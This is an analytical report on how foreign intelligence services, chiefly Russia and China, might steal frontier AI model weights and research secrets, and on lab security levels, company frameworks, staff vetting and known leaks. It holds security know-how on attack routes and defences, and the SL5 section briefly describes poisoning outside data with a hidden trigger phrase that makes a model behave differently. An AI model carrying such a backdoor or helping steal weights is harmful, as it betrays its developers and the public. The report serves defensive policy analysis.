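Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. A week later, in its first announcement, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the hackers had reached source code or AI systems. In a March update, it said they had used secrets from the stolen e-mails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems, and were still attacking. They had made up to ten times as many password-guessing attempts in February as in January. Microsoft also said it had found no evidence of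 a breach of the systems it runs for customers, but the update did not mention AI systems.

The hackers also took messages between Microsoft and federal agencies, according to CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024). Some customers had e-mailed passwords or other secrets to Microsoft, and the company had to warn them. An AI laboratory that had done the same could have given the SVR a way into its systems, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

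The SolarWinds operation took long preparation and careful programming, while the 2023 break-in depended on an account that Microsoft should have closed or protected. A laboratory with excellent security around its weights could still be vulnerable to the second kind of attack through a forgotten account.

### The Igor D'iu case

In November 2026, American prosecutors charged a 25-year-old Russian, Igor D'iu, with spying on employees of a technology company in Palo Alto, California. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not named the company, but Reuters and the BBC's Russian service identified it as Palantir, according to Meduza's *U.S. charges 25-year-old Russian with spying on Palantir employees* (2026). Palantir makes data-analysis software that the American military and Ukraine use, but it does not build frontier models.

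D'iu comes from Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, and had worked in fitness clubs, tattoo parlours and transport, according to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees in Palo Alto* (2026). Prosecutors say his handlers recruited him over Telegram. In June 2026 he flew from Istanbul to Mexico City, and the handlers put him in touch with someone who helped him cross the US border illegally, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026).

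*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what D'iu allegedly did next. He sat in cafés near the office and photographed employees' laptop screens. He also carried a laptop and Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely, to "collect data from any Company employees in range". These assignments lasted from a few minutes to three hours. Once, in the middle of the night, he left the laptop somewhere and came back for it later.

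D'iu's handlers sent him profiles of employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, careers, and "strengths and weaknesses". They told him to dress as a food delivery driver and knock on doors to check who lived there. On about 3 September he followed a woman's car for nearly 30 miles from the office towards San Francisco. She made illegal turns and ran a red light to lose him, then called the police. When officers contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

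On his handlers' orders, D'iu changed cars and phone numbers and went to Nevada, then returned a few weeks later. The FBI traced him partly through his own accounts, which showed Google searches for the company, employees' addresses and ways to avoid border checkpoints. Agents found about $18,000 in cash at his home and intercepted forged documents on their way to him from Kyrgyzstan. He had received three cash payments of $15,000. Before each one, he photographed the serial number of a dollar bill for his handlers, and the courier compared the photograph with the bill to confirm D'iu's identity.

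The FBI arrested D'iu on 30 October. He is charged with conspiring to act as a foreign agent, acting as one, stalking and identity-document fraud, which together carry a maximum of 21 years in prison. His next hearing is on 17 December, according to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency.

Prosecutors say the motive was the war in Ukraine. D'iu's handlers told him he was working for "the Motherland" and that Palantir was supplying weapons for use against Russia. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, called the alleged stalking a state-sponsored operation to "target and harass" employees because the company helps Ukraine (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* (2026)). The Insider notes that in May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had said Palantir's technology supported strikes deep inside Russia.

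The FBI says the Russian government recruited, directed and paid D'iu. The public evidence is mostly circumstantial. Anyone could have sent Telegram messages invoking the Motherland, and Martin reports that couriers for Russian money-laundering networks in Britain have used the same dollar-bill check. But the profiles, remote equipment and forged passport took organisation and money, and it is hard to think of a private group with the same interest in Palantir's staff.

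The operation does not seem to have obtained much. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Russian agent charged in US with surveilling Palantir staff over Ukraine war*, the court filings do not indicate whether the handlers collected any data, and a person familiar with the company's thinking said the attempted breach had failed. The newspaper also cites NBC as saying this is the first known case since the war began of a Russian spy operating in the United States against an American technology company.

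The FBI sees the case as part of Russia's growing reliance on "disposable agents". Russia has fewer professional intelligence officers in place than it used to. In 2017 the United States made it close its San Francisco consulate, which American officials had long suspected of spying on Silicon Valley. In October 2024 the head of MI5 said that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats since the invasion of Ukraine, most of them spies.

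A man like D'iu could not get a research job at OpenAI, but he can find out where engineers live and put equipment within range of their laptops, which hackers in Moscow can't do themselves. An AI laboratory could attract the same attention by working with the military. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

### Why Russia may want weights less

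Russia's known efforts to get foreign technology have focused on parts. In 2012 American prosecutors accused Alexander Fishenko, the owner of a Texas export firm, and ten others of scheming to evade export controls on microelectronics (Hays, 2012). They said he was working for the Russian military, and he later pleaded guilty.

Russia's army is at war and immediately needs components that a language model can't replace. Cases from 2023 show the contrast with China. A China-linked defendant faced charges of stealing Apple's source code for self-driving technology, while Russians faced charges over aircraft parts (SC Media). Prosecutors also accused a Greek businessman of smuggling equipment to Russia, including some for nuclear weapons testing (SpaceWar).

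Russia is short of AI chips. It can't make advanced ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to Russia since 2022. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, built a supercomputer in 2021 with about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. The largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of newer chips.

Some chips still reach Russia. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight chips, so together they could hold almost 8,900. On the same assumptions as for China, a secret unit running 1,000 hacking agents might need between 110 and 1,100 chips. Russia could therefore run a stolen model on a small scale, but it would struggle to serve it to a large public or train a competitive successor.

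Russian companies train AI models. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, develops GigaChat and in November 2025 published a version with 702 billion weights. Others start from Chinese models. In 2025 Yandex built one of its models from the weights of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and T-Bank also built its T-Pro models on Qwen.

A Russian intelligence service can do the same without stealing anything. Three servers with eight 80-gigabyte H100 chips each would have enough memory to hold Kimi K3, the largest of the Chinese open-weight models described earlier. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that malware it linked to the GRU, with only moderate confidence, was sending requests to a free Chinese model, Qwen, which wrote commands for searching the victim's computer.

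Because free models are available, the advantage of stealing an American model is limited to its lead over the best free one. That lead averages about seven months for released models. An intelligence service that could wait that long could avoid the difficulty of stealing one.

The war also takes much of Russia's money and attention. Defence and security accounted for about 40 per cent of planned federal spending in 2025. Much of the AI used at the front, such as software that guides drones to their targets, has to run on a small onboard chip, which is far too small for a model with a trillion weights.

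Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Their departure weakens the domestic industry, but some now work for foreign companies and still have family in Russia. The SVR could threaten those relatives, just as the MSS could threaten an engineer's parents in China.

### What the Soviet Union did with stolen technology

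Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, independently passed on information about the same design, which helped Moscow check that Fuchs's material was genuine. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American one.

Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, because its scientists had to repeat many of the measurements, build reactors and, above all, find enough uranium. The historian David Holloway judged that the country could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so the theft saved perhaps two or three years. The design was useful because the Soviet Union already had excellent physicists and a government willing to spend almost anything on the project.

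Later thefts were broader. The KGB had a directorate for scientific and technical intelligence, whose officers abroad belonged to a branch called Line X. In 1981 and 1982, Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the directorate, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents on its work. They showed that Line X had stolen Western technology for years on a scale that shocked American officials. Gus Weiss, who worked on the case at the White House, concluded that much of Soviet research relied on Western results.

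Yet the Soviet Union fell further behind in computing. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which had gone on sale a few years earlier. Its versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories also struggled to make the components reliably and in large numbers. Copying also became riskier once the Americans had Vetrov's list of what Line X wanted. According to Weiss, the CIA arranged for the Soviet Union to obtain defective chips and designs.

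Stolen weights would avoid the manufacturing problem, since a copy works as well as the original. But without the chips and researchers to improve a stolen model, Russia would have to keep stealing new ones, much as Soviet computer makers had to keep copying IBM.

### Why one stolen model might be enough

A hacking or propaganda unit needs a model that is better than the free ones and doesn't refuse requests. It doesn't need a large industry behind it, or a successor to the model straight away. If an unreleased American model could find software flaws that no other model could, a few months of exclusive use might be worth a great deal to the GRU in a war. Russian hackers already use AI extensively. Anthropic reported in September on one such group, which appears to be Midnight Blizzard.

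In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A leader who believes that could order the theft of a model even without a plan to make money from it.

Russia could also trade a stolen model. It depends heavily on China for electronics and could offer the weights in exchange for chips or drone parts. This is speculation. Russia would have to reveal something about its operation to make the offer, and China might prefer to steal a model itself.

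Russia could also publish the weights. This would take Russia almost no effort, and it would damage the American company and end its control over who uses the model. Russian services have often leaked stolen e-mails. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Nobody has proved who was behind the group, but the GRU used one of the tools in NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage. The drawback for Russia is that Ukraine could also download a published model.

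A country that can't catch up with its rivals may also gain from slowing them down. US prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over hacking that caused emergency shutdowns at a foreign industrial facility (GigaLaw's *U.S. Indicts Four Russian Government Employees in Hacking Campaign*). They also describe NoName057(16), a group that attacks infrastructure, as a "state-sanctioned project" (Washington Examiner's *Justice Department indicts Ukrainian national accused of Russia-backed cyberattacks*). Hackers trying to slow down an AI laboratory might erase checkpoints or interrupt a training run, neither of which would require moving a large file out.

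Russia is less likely than China to steal model weights, in part because it can use Chinese models for free. It may pose a greater threat than China of sabotage and leaks.

### China and Russia compared

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Catch up in AI; strengthen industry, spying and the military | Win the war and weaken Ukraine's supporters; AI is a secondary aim |
| Main methods | Hacking by services and contractors, recruitment, talent programmes | Hacking through suppliers and weak accounts, agents hired online, smuggling |
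| Skill | Very high, with far more people | Very high among the best hackers; hired agents can be clumsy |
| Ability to use weights | Strong, with large AI companies and many engineers | Enough for secret use; weak for mass products or successors |
| Appetite for sabotage | Has broken into infrastructure, but with few known destructive attacks | High, especially against Ukraine |
| Public evidence of targeting AI laboratories | Ding's conviction, without proof that the state ordered the theft; OpenAI's report of malicious e-mails from a China-based group | No known public case of attempted weight theft; SVR interest in AI in the Netherlands; allegations about Palantir, which is not a frontier laboratory |

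## How well are the laboratories defended, and what would stop a top-tier service?

The leading American laboratories can probably keep out most criminal hackers, but none has shown that it could stop a skilled intelligence service from stealing its weights. Anthropic says it can't promise to stop one. Security specialists have drawn up designs for laboratories that might withstand such a service, but research there would be slower and less convenient.

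### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match its five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A laboratory at SL3, for example, should withstand an OC3 attacker such as a criminal gang. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs, multi-factor login, regular updates, commercial security products |
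| SL2 | Most individual professional hackers | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, tests by elite hired hackers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Hardware limits on output, weights encrypted even during use, integrity tests for staff |
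| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a laboratory at that level.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, they would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker with that administrator's password can bypass them all.

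Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A laboratory with SL4 encryption and guards could still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on an SL1 server.

The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory while a chip processes it. In mid-2024, the technology was not yet ready for everyday use with large models. The experts disagreed most about measures that would make it harder for staff to work together.

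RAND published five matching levels for research secrets in 2026. It thought most frontier developers might already have the lower-level measures, because these are close to normal good practice.

### What the companies promise

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protection such a model would need. Only some name the attackers the protection is meant to stop.

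Anthropic's safety framework has been the most specific about which attackers it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version that covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covered state hackers only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Chinese state hackers who tried common passwords at hundreds of companies would therefore be covered, but they would probably not be covered if they spent six months devising a new way into Anthropic.

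The 2025 policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, this definition could include technicians at Anthropic's cloud providers, who are among the people a foreign service would most like to recruit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day attacks as "out of scope" and adds that no frontier developer is secure enough against them, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to be more transparent when it announced its rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February. The current version of the policy (2026), which took effect in July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's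 own plans.

The other developers' published promises vary a great deal.

| Developer | Published aim | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025–26) | Stop non-state attackers and untargeted state hacking | Sophisticated insiders; states using new methods |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Gangs and insiders at SL2; leading states at SL3; their top-priority operations at SL4 |
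| OpenAI (2025) | A list of security controls, with no RAND level | Doesn't say |
| Meta (2025) | Restricted access and protection against theft for high-risk models | Doesn't say |
| xAI (2025) | Stop a motivated non-state attacker | All states |
| Z.ai (2024) | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | Doesn't say |

IFP, a Washington think tank, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths. A criminal gang or an employee might be able to steal a model protected at that level. DeepMind reserves its higher levels for models that could transform AI research, so under its framework it would protect its technical lead more strongly than it would protect the public from some direct dangers.

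IFP also complained that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists controls, such as restricting access and monitoring for intruders, but it doesn't say which attackers they should defeat, so an outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged that Meta's framework set the trigger for action too high and left unclear who would decide. It found that xAI had set numerical risk thresholds without explaining which safeguards would follow if a model crossed them.

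Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed international commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including one to protect unreleased weights. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so it has fewer to protect. The most capable attacker likely to try to steal the rest is an American intelligence service.

### Where they probably stand

A framework describes what a company intends to do, so it can't show how secure the company is today. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

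Faisal reports that Anthropic objected to the assessments because RAND made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact score, since outsiders cannot see many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3. But Anthropic conceded the main point about state attackers in its August report, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

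Other estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3, with some perhaps beginning work on SL4. These are informed guesses, and they may draw on the same small group of people.

Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google has run a very large security operation for years and makes many of its own chips, which should help, but it took Google 19 months to discover what Linwei Ding was doing.

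### Office security and former spies

In November 2026 the Financial Times reported on how the companies were protecting their offices and staff. According to Constantin's summary, OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated private meeting rooms from those that visitors can use. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

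The companies have also hired people who know how intelligence services work. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. An Anthropic advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. The company has also recruited former intelligence staff to look for risks among its own employees.

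Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Former spies are being offered $500,000, according to the headline. Even at that salary, 33 people would cost about $17 million a year, far less than training a frontier model.

Turnstiles and separate meeting rooms mostly protect conversations, screens and whiteboards. They would do little against a hacker in another country, but they suit research secrets, which are hard to protect in any other way. They also came late. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about its security before it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Several former employees said they weren't surprised by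 the recorder found in a conference room in September 2026.

### What SL5 would take

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, work on its technical side. The first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

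The draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research. Such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could disconnect the model from the internet without giving up its main source of value.

All work on protected models takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can link several sites, but data sent between them must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

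Machines that handle the weights sit in separate enclaves inside that network. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Most researchers work outside the enclaves, and hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave.

The weights should reach the chip encrypted, and only the chip should be able to decrypt them, so that a hacker who controls the rest of the server sees scrambled data. Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor.

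The buildings follow American government rules for rooms where people handle top-secret intelligence. The walls block stray radio signals, and people enter through a small chamber that stops anyone from following them in.

Employees are sorted into five tiers by what they can access. Those in the lowest tier get basic background checks. For the top tiers, investigators interview the employees and their references. Only top-tier staff can enter protected areas unescorted, and they have to work in pairs.

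Some of these requirements conflict with the way laboratories now train models. A training run spread over several data centres has to exchange far more data between them than the cap would allow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might carry encrypted disks between sites once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that such training might be infeasible.

An isolated laboratory also needs new data, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it. For example, ordinary-looking text might train a model to behave differently when a certain phrase appears. The draft calls for laboratories to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but states that no known method reliably catches a skilled attacker.

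### A data centre built only to run models

Running a finished model is simpler than developing one, and therefore easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings used only to run finished models.

The design relies on data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A simple one is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. Since the sensor's end can't send light back, hackers can't reverse the flow by changing the software. A service that answers questions must still send its answers out, so the design must combine diodes with strict control of the outgoing path.

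RAND also recommends dividing the system into separate parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts do what their specifications say. These proofs are practical only for small, simple components, and they don't help if the specification is wrong.

Laboratories could keep the weights inside hardware that never releases them. Banks already protect encryption keys with sealed devices called hardware security modules. The device uses the key to sign or decrypt a message, but has no command for revealing it. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI, which would take in text and return only text. A frontier model needs many chips, so the sealed unit might have to be a whole rack of machines.

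RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Two years later it says these centres can be built now with proven technology. The later claim is much narrower because it covers only centres with fixed software, few connections and hardly any visitors. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. They would suit a military model that changes twice a year, but not a chatbot that changes every week. The next step is detailed design and prototypes, so the claim has not yet been tested in a real building.

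### Time, cost and lost speed

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The online essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment.

A laboratory could prepare its buildings and chips for SL5 now and switch it on later, which would put off the daily inconvenience. But six months is nearly as long as the average American lead over China, and an intelligence service that got in before the switch could already have taken the weights or planted something in the equipment.

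Slower development may matter more than the price of better security. Rosen said better security would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees, all of which could slow development, according to Mehta. IFP points out that a company that takes these measures alone falls behind its competitors.

As a rough calculation, if strict security slows a laboratory by 10 per cent, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, the security is worthwhile once it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7). If it slowed the laboratory by 30 per cent, it would have to cut the chance by 51 points, which few measures could do.

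This calculation includes only the lead and leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, most of which would fall on other people. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than the public would want. This is the best argument for rules that apply to every laboratory. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

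### Can anything in daily use be safe from a state?

Some security specialists, including a few of the experts RAND consulted, think real SL5 security is impossible.

The case for doubting that a laboratory could stop a top-tier service is strongest for a model that people use every day. Someone has to maintain the machines, approve the software and deliver the spare parts, and the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model. A state that can keep trying for years needs only one mistake to succeed. Even the NSA, despite its expertise in secrecy, lost documents to Edward Snowden and hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers.

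Critics also doubt that companies would fully adopt the measures. A firm might agree to isolate its network but then make exceptions for remote engineers and an important customer, which could leave the network connected to the outside.

The usual reply is that defences should make theft slow, expensive and likely to fail. A reasonable target might be an 85 per cent chance that a top-priority operation fails to get the weights within two years. If the risk were constant, the chance of a theft in any seven-month period would be about 5 per cent (1 − 0.85^(7/24)). By the time a theft succeeded, the owner would often have a better model, and the service would have used hundreds of skilled people who could have been spying on something else.

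The reply works well when weights lose value as they age, but less well for a model with a uniquely dangerous ability, where a single theft at any time could be a disaster. Nobody can check the 85 per cent in advance, because the hackers hired to test a laboratory don't have a billion dollars, decades of hidden access or permission to threaten an engineer's family.

RAND itself describes the lower levels as "likely" to thwart their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. Even if the critics are right about OC5, a laboratory that reached SL4 would still block most of the hundred or more lesser operations that each leading state can run every year.

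### Screening staff

Technical barriers can't remove the need to trust some people, so laboratories have to decide whom to trust and how to vet them. The hardest question is whether a person's links to China should affect that decision.

The security case for considering employees' foreign ties is that the Chinese state has unusual power over people with family in China, and has used it. Ding's conviction shows that an engineer at a leading American company was willing to take AI secrets to benefit that state. The American government asks about foreign relatives and contacts when it grants security clearances, and it would be odd for a company facing the same intelligence services to ignore such ties.

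But Chinese-born researchers do much of America's AI research. Among top AI researchers at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. These figures are based on researchers with papers at one leading conference in 2022, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, seven of the 11 new hires it named were born in China, according to The New York Times.

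Excluding all such people would make a laboratory much weaker and still leave it with spies. Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees were born in China, and each has a 0.3 per cent chance of being a source for a foreign service, six times the 0.05 per cent chance for everyone else. These figures are invented and deliberately favour exclusion.

The chance of at least one source is then about 71 per cent. If the laboratory replaced all 300 with people from the lower-risk group, the chance would fall to 39 per cent. On average, about 299 of the 300 people it dismissed would have been honest. The benefit would probably be smaller than this, because a service that knew about the policy would concentrate on recruiting everyone else. Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes, who both spied for foreign services, were American citizens.

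The United States has already tried a programme focused on one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative to pursue economic espionage and other threats from China. It included real spying cases, such as that of Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer who targeted aircraft engines, but it also came to include cases against many academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or jobs.

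MIT Technology Review examined 77 China Initiative cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Of the 148 defendants, nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants, including hackers, are in China, where American police can't arrest them. Prosecutors did worse in cases against academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen four months later.

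The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful impression of bias.

The programme frightened many people it never charged. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22, and 61 per cent said they had thought about leaving the country. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may be over-represented, and thinking about leaving does not mean that someone will leave. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, later followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

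Losing even a few researchers can matter. Qian Xuesen helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, then lost his security clearance in 1950 because the government suspected him of communism. It held him in the country for five years before letting him go to China, where he led its missile development.

A laboratory can avoid most of this dilemma by screening people according to their access. Thiergart and colleagues would reserve the deepest checks for people who can reach the weights or other critical systems. If there are 50 such people, investigators can examine each person's debts, contacts and family situation for anything that could be used to pressure them. They can also offer help to an employee whose relatives receive threats, which is much more useful if employees believe they won't lose their jobs for reporting a threat.

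American law also limits how private companies can vet people. It generally forbids them to reject people because of their national origin, except for some jobs that require a government clearance, and it bars most of them from using lie detectors. Companies can't search intelligence files either. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

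### What the government does

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not doing enough to protect AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that if he were in the MSS today, he would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the fight against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place people in American firms.

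The testimony is useful mainly as an account of how the government is organised, because the witnesses offered little new evidence of spying on laboratories. Counterintelligence officers have traditionally protected government secrets, but some of the most valuable secrets now belong to companies.

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, but nearly a quarter of its agents were working on immigration enforcement, according to FBI figures that Senator Mark Warner released in October 2025. The figures cover the whole bureau, so they don't show how many agents counterintelligence lost.

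Recent presidential orders on quantum computing require the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect American quantum research from foreign spies. Defense One reported that AI had nothing equivalent at the time of the hearing, although the White House had told national security agencies to help safeguard advanced models. In December Rosen was still calling for the government to give laboratories classified threat assessments and expert help.

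The US government already offers some help. The NSA has had a centre for AI security since 2023. In July 2026 NIST, the government's standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that operators need to plan for capable states and sophisticated insiders because these buildings concentrate so much value.

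A classified warning could help a laboratory more than another general standard. If the FBI tells a laboratory that a foreign service has just recruited someone at a cloud company, the laboratory can check what that person's colleagues have access to. But the FBI might withhold the warning to protect its source, and someone at the laboratory needs a clearance to receive it.

The government could vet everyone who has access to the weights, using records that no company has. But many of the researchers who build frontier models would not qualify, because the United States gives security clearances almost exclusively to its own citizens. Clearances also would not stop every insider, since Aldrich Ames, Ana Montes and Edward Snowden all held them.

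## Have weights or architectures already been taken?

No public evidence proves that a foreign intelligence service has stolen a frontier model's weights. Outsiders have certainly obtained research secrets, and the architecture of at least one closed model has probably leaked. The lack of proof that weights were stolen is hard to interpret, because a service that had them would keep quiet and the laboratory might not know about the theft.

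### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They noted reports of other breaches and thought that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. As of early December 2026, still no company, court or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model. But weights and other secrets have got out in other ways.

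| When | What got out | How | Known link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Google's documents on AI chips and data centres | An engineer, Linwei Ding, copied them | He meant to benefit the Chinese state |
| October 2022 | Code and weights of NovelAI's image generator | Hackers broke into its code repositories | None |
| Early 2023 | Staff discussions of OpenAI's research | A hacker got into an internal forum | None |
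| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Someone put a copy meant for researchers online | None |
| January 2024 | Weights of an older Mistral model | A customer's employee leaked them | None |
| 2025 | Files about xAI's Grok models (alleged) | An engineer copied them before leaving | None alleged |
| September 2026 | Recordings of OpenAI meetings (alleged) | An employee hid a recorder | Contacts with Saudi officials, but no proof of direction |

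Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had already published a paper on the model's architecture and training, so the weights were what outsiders mainly lacked. The company asked websites to remove copies but could not recall those already downloaded. Nobody has connected a government to the leak, though any intelligence service could have downloaded the files.

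The Mistral model appeared under the name miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model.

Both leaks became public because the person responsible wanted others to have the model, whereas a spy would want to keep the theft secret. The two cases are good evidence that weights can leak through partners, but they can't show how often someone secretly takes a copy.

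Hackers stole weights from NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, and the files soon spread over file-sharing networks. NovelAI was far from a frontier laboratory, and the thieves have no known connection to a state. Still, the theft is a reason to limit the finding by Bengio and colleagues to leading models.

In the White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios described distillation, although some later accounts say the memo alleged that China had stolen weights. He acknowledged that the resulting models fell short of the originals, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would be the same model. The September warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI was also about distillation, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. The American government may know of thefts of weights that it has not disclosed,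 but neither document alleges one.

### Architectures

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing its design. Four months later SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reported that the model had about 1.8 trillion weights in 120 layers, with 16 "experts", two of which it used for each token. OpenAI never confirmed this. In a March 2024 presentation, Nvidia's Jensen Huang used as an example a "GPT" mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion weights, which fits the leaked figure.

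If SemiAnalysis was right, someone who knew the design had talked. A state intelligence service that wanted the same information could very likely have got it too, since it can hack computers and threaten people's relatives, which an industry newsletter can't. But an outline like this leaves out much that an engineer would need, such as how OpenAI kept the training stable.

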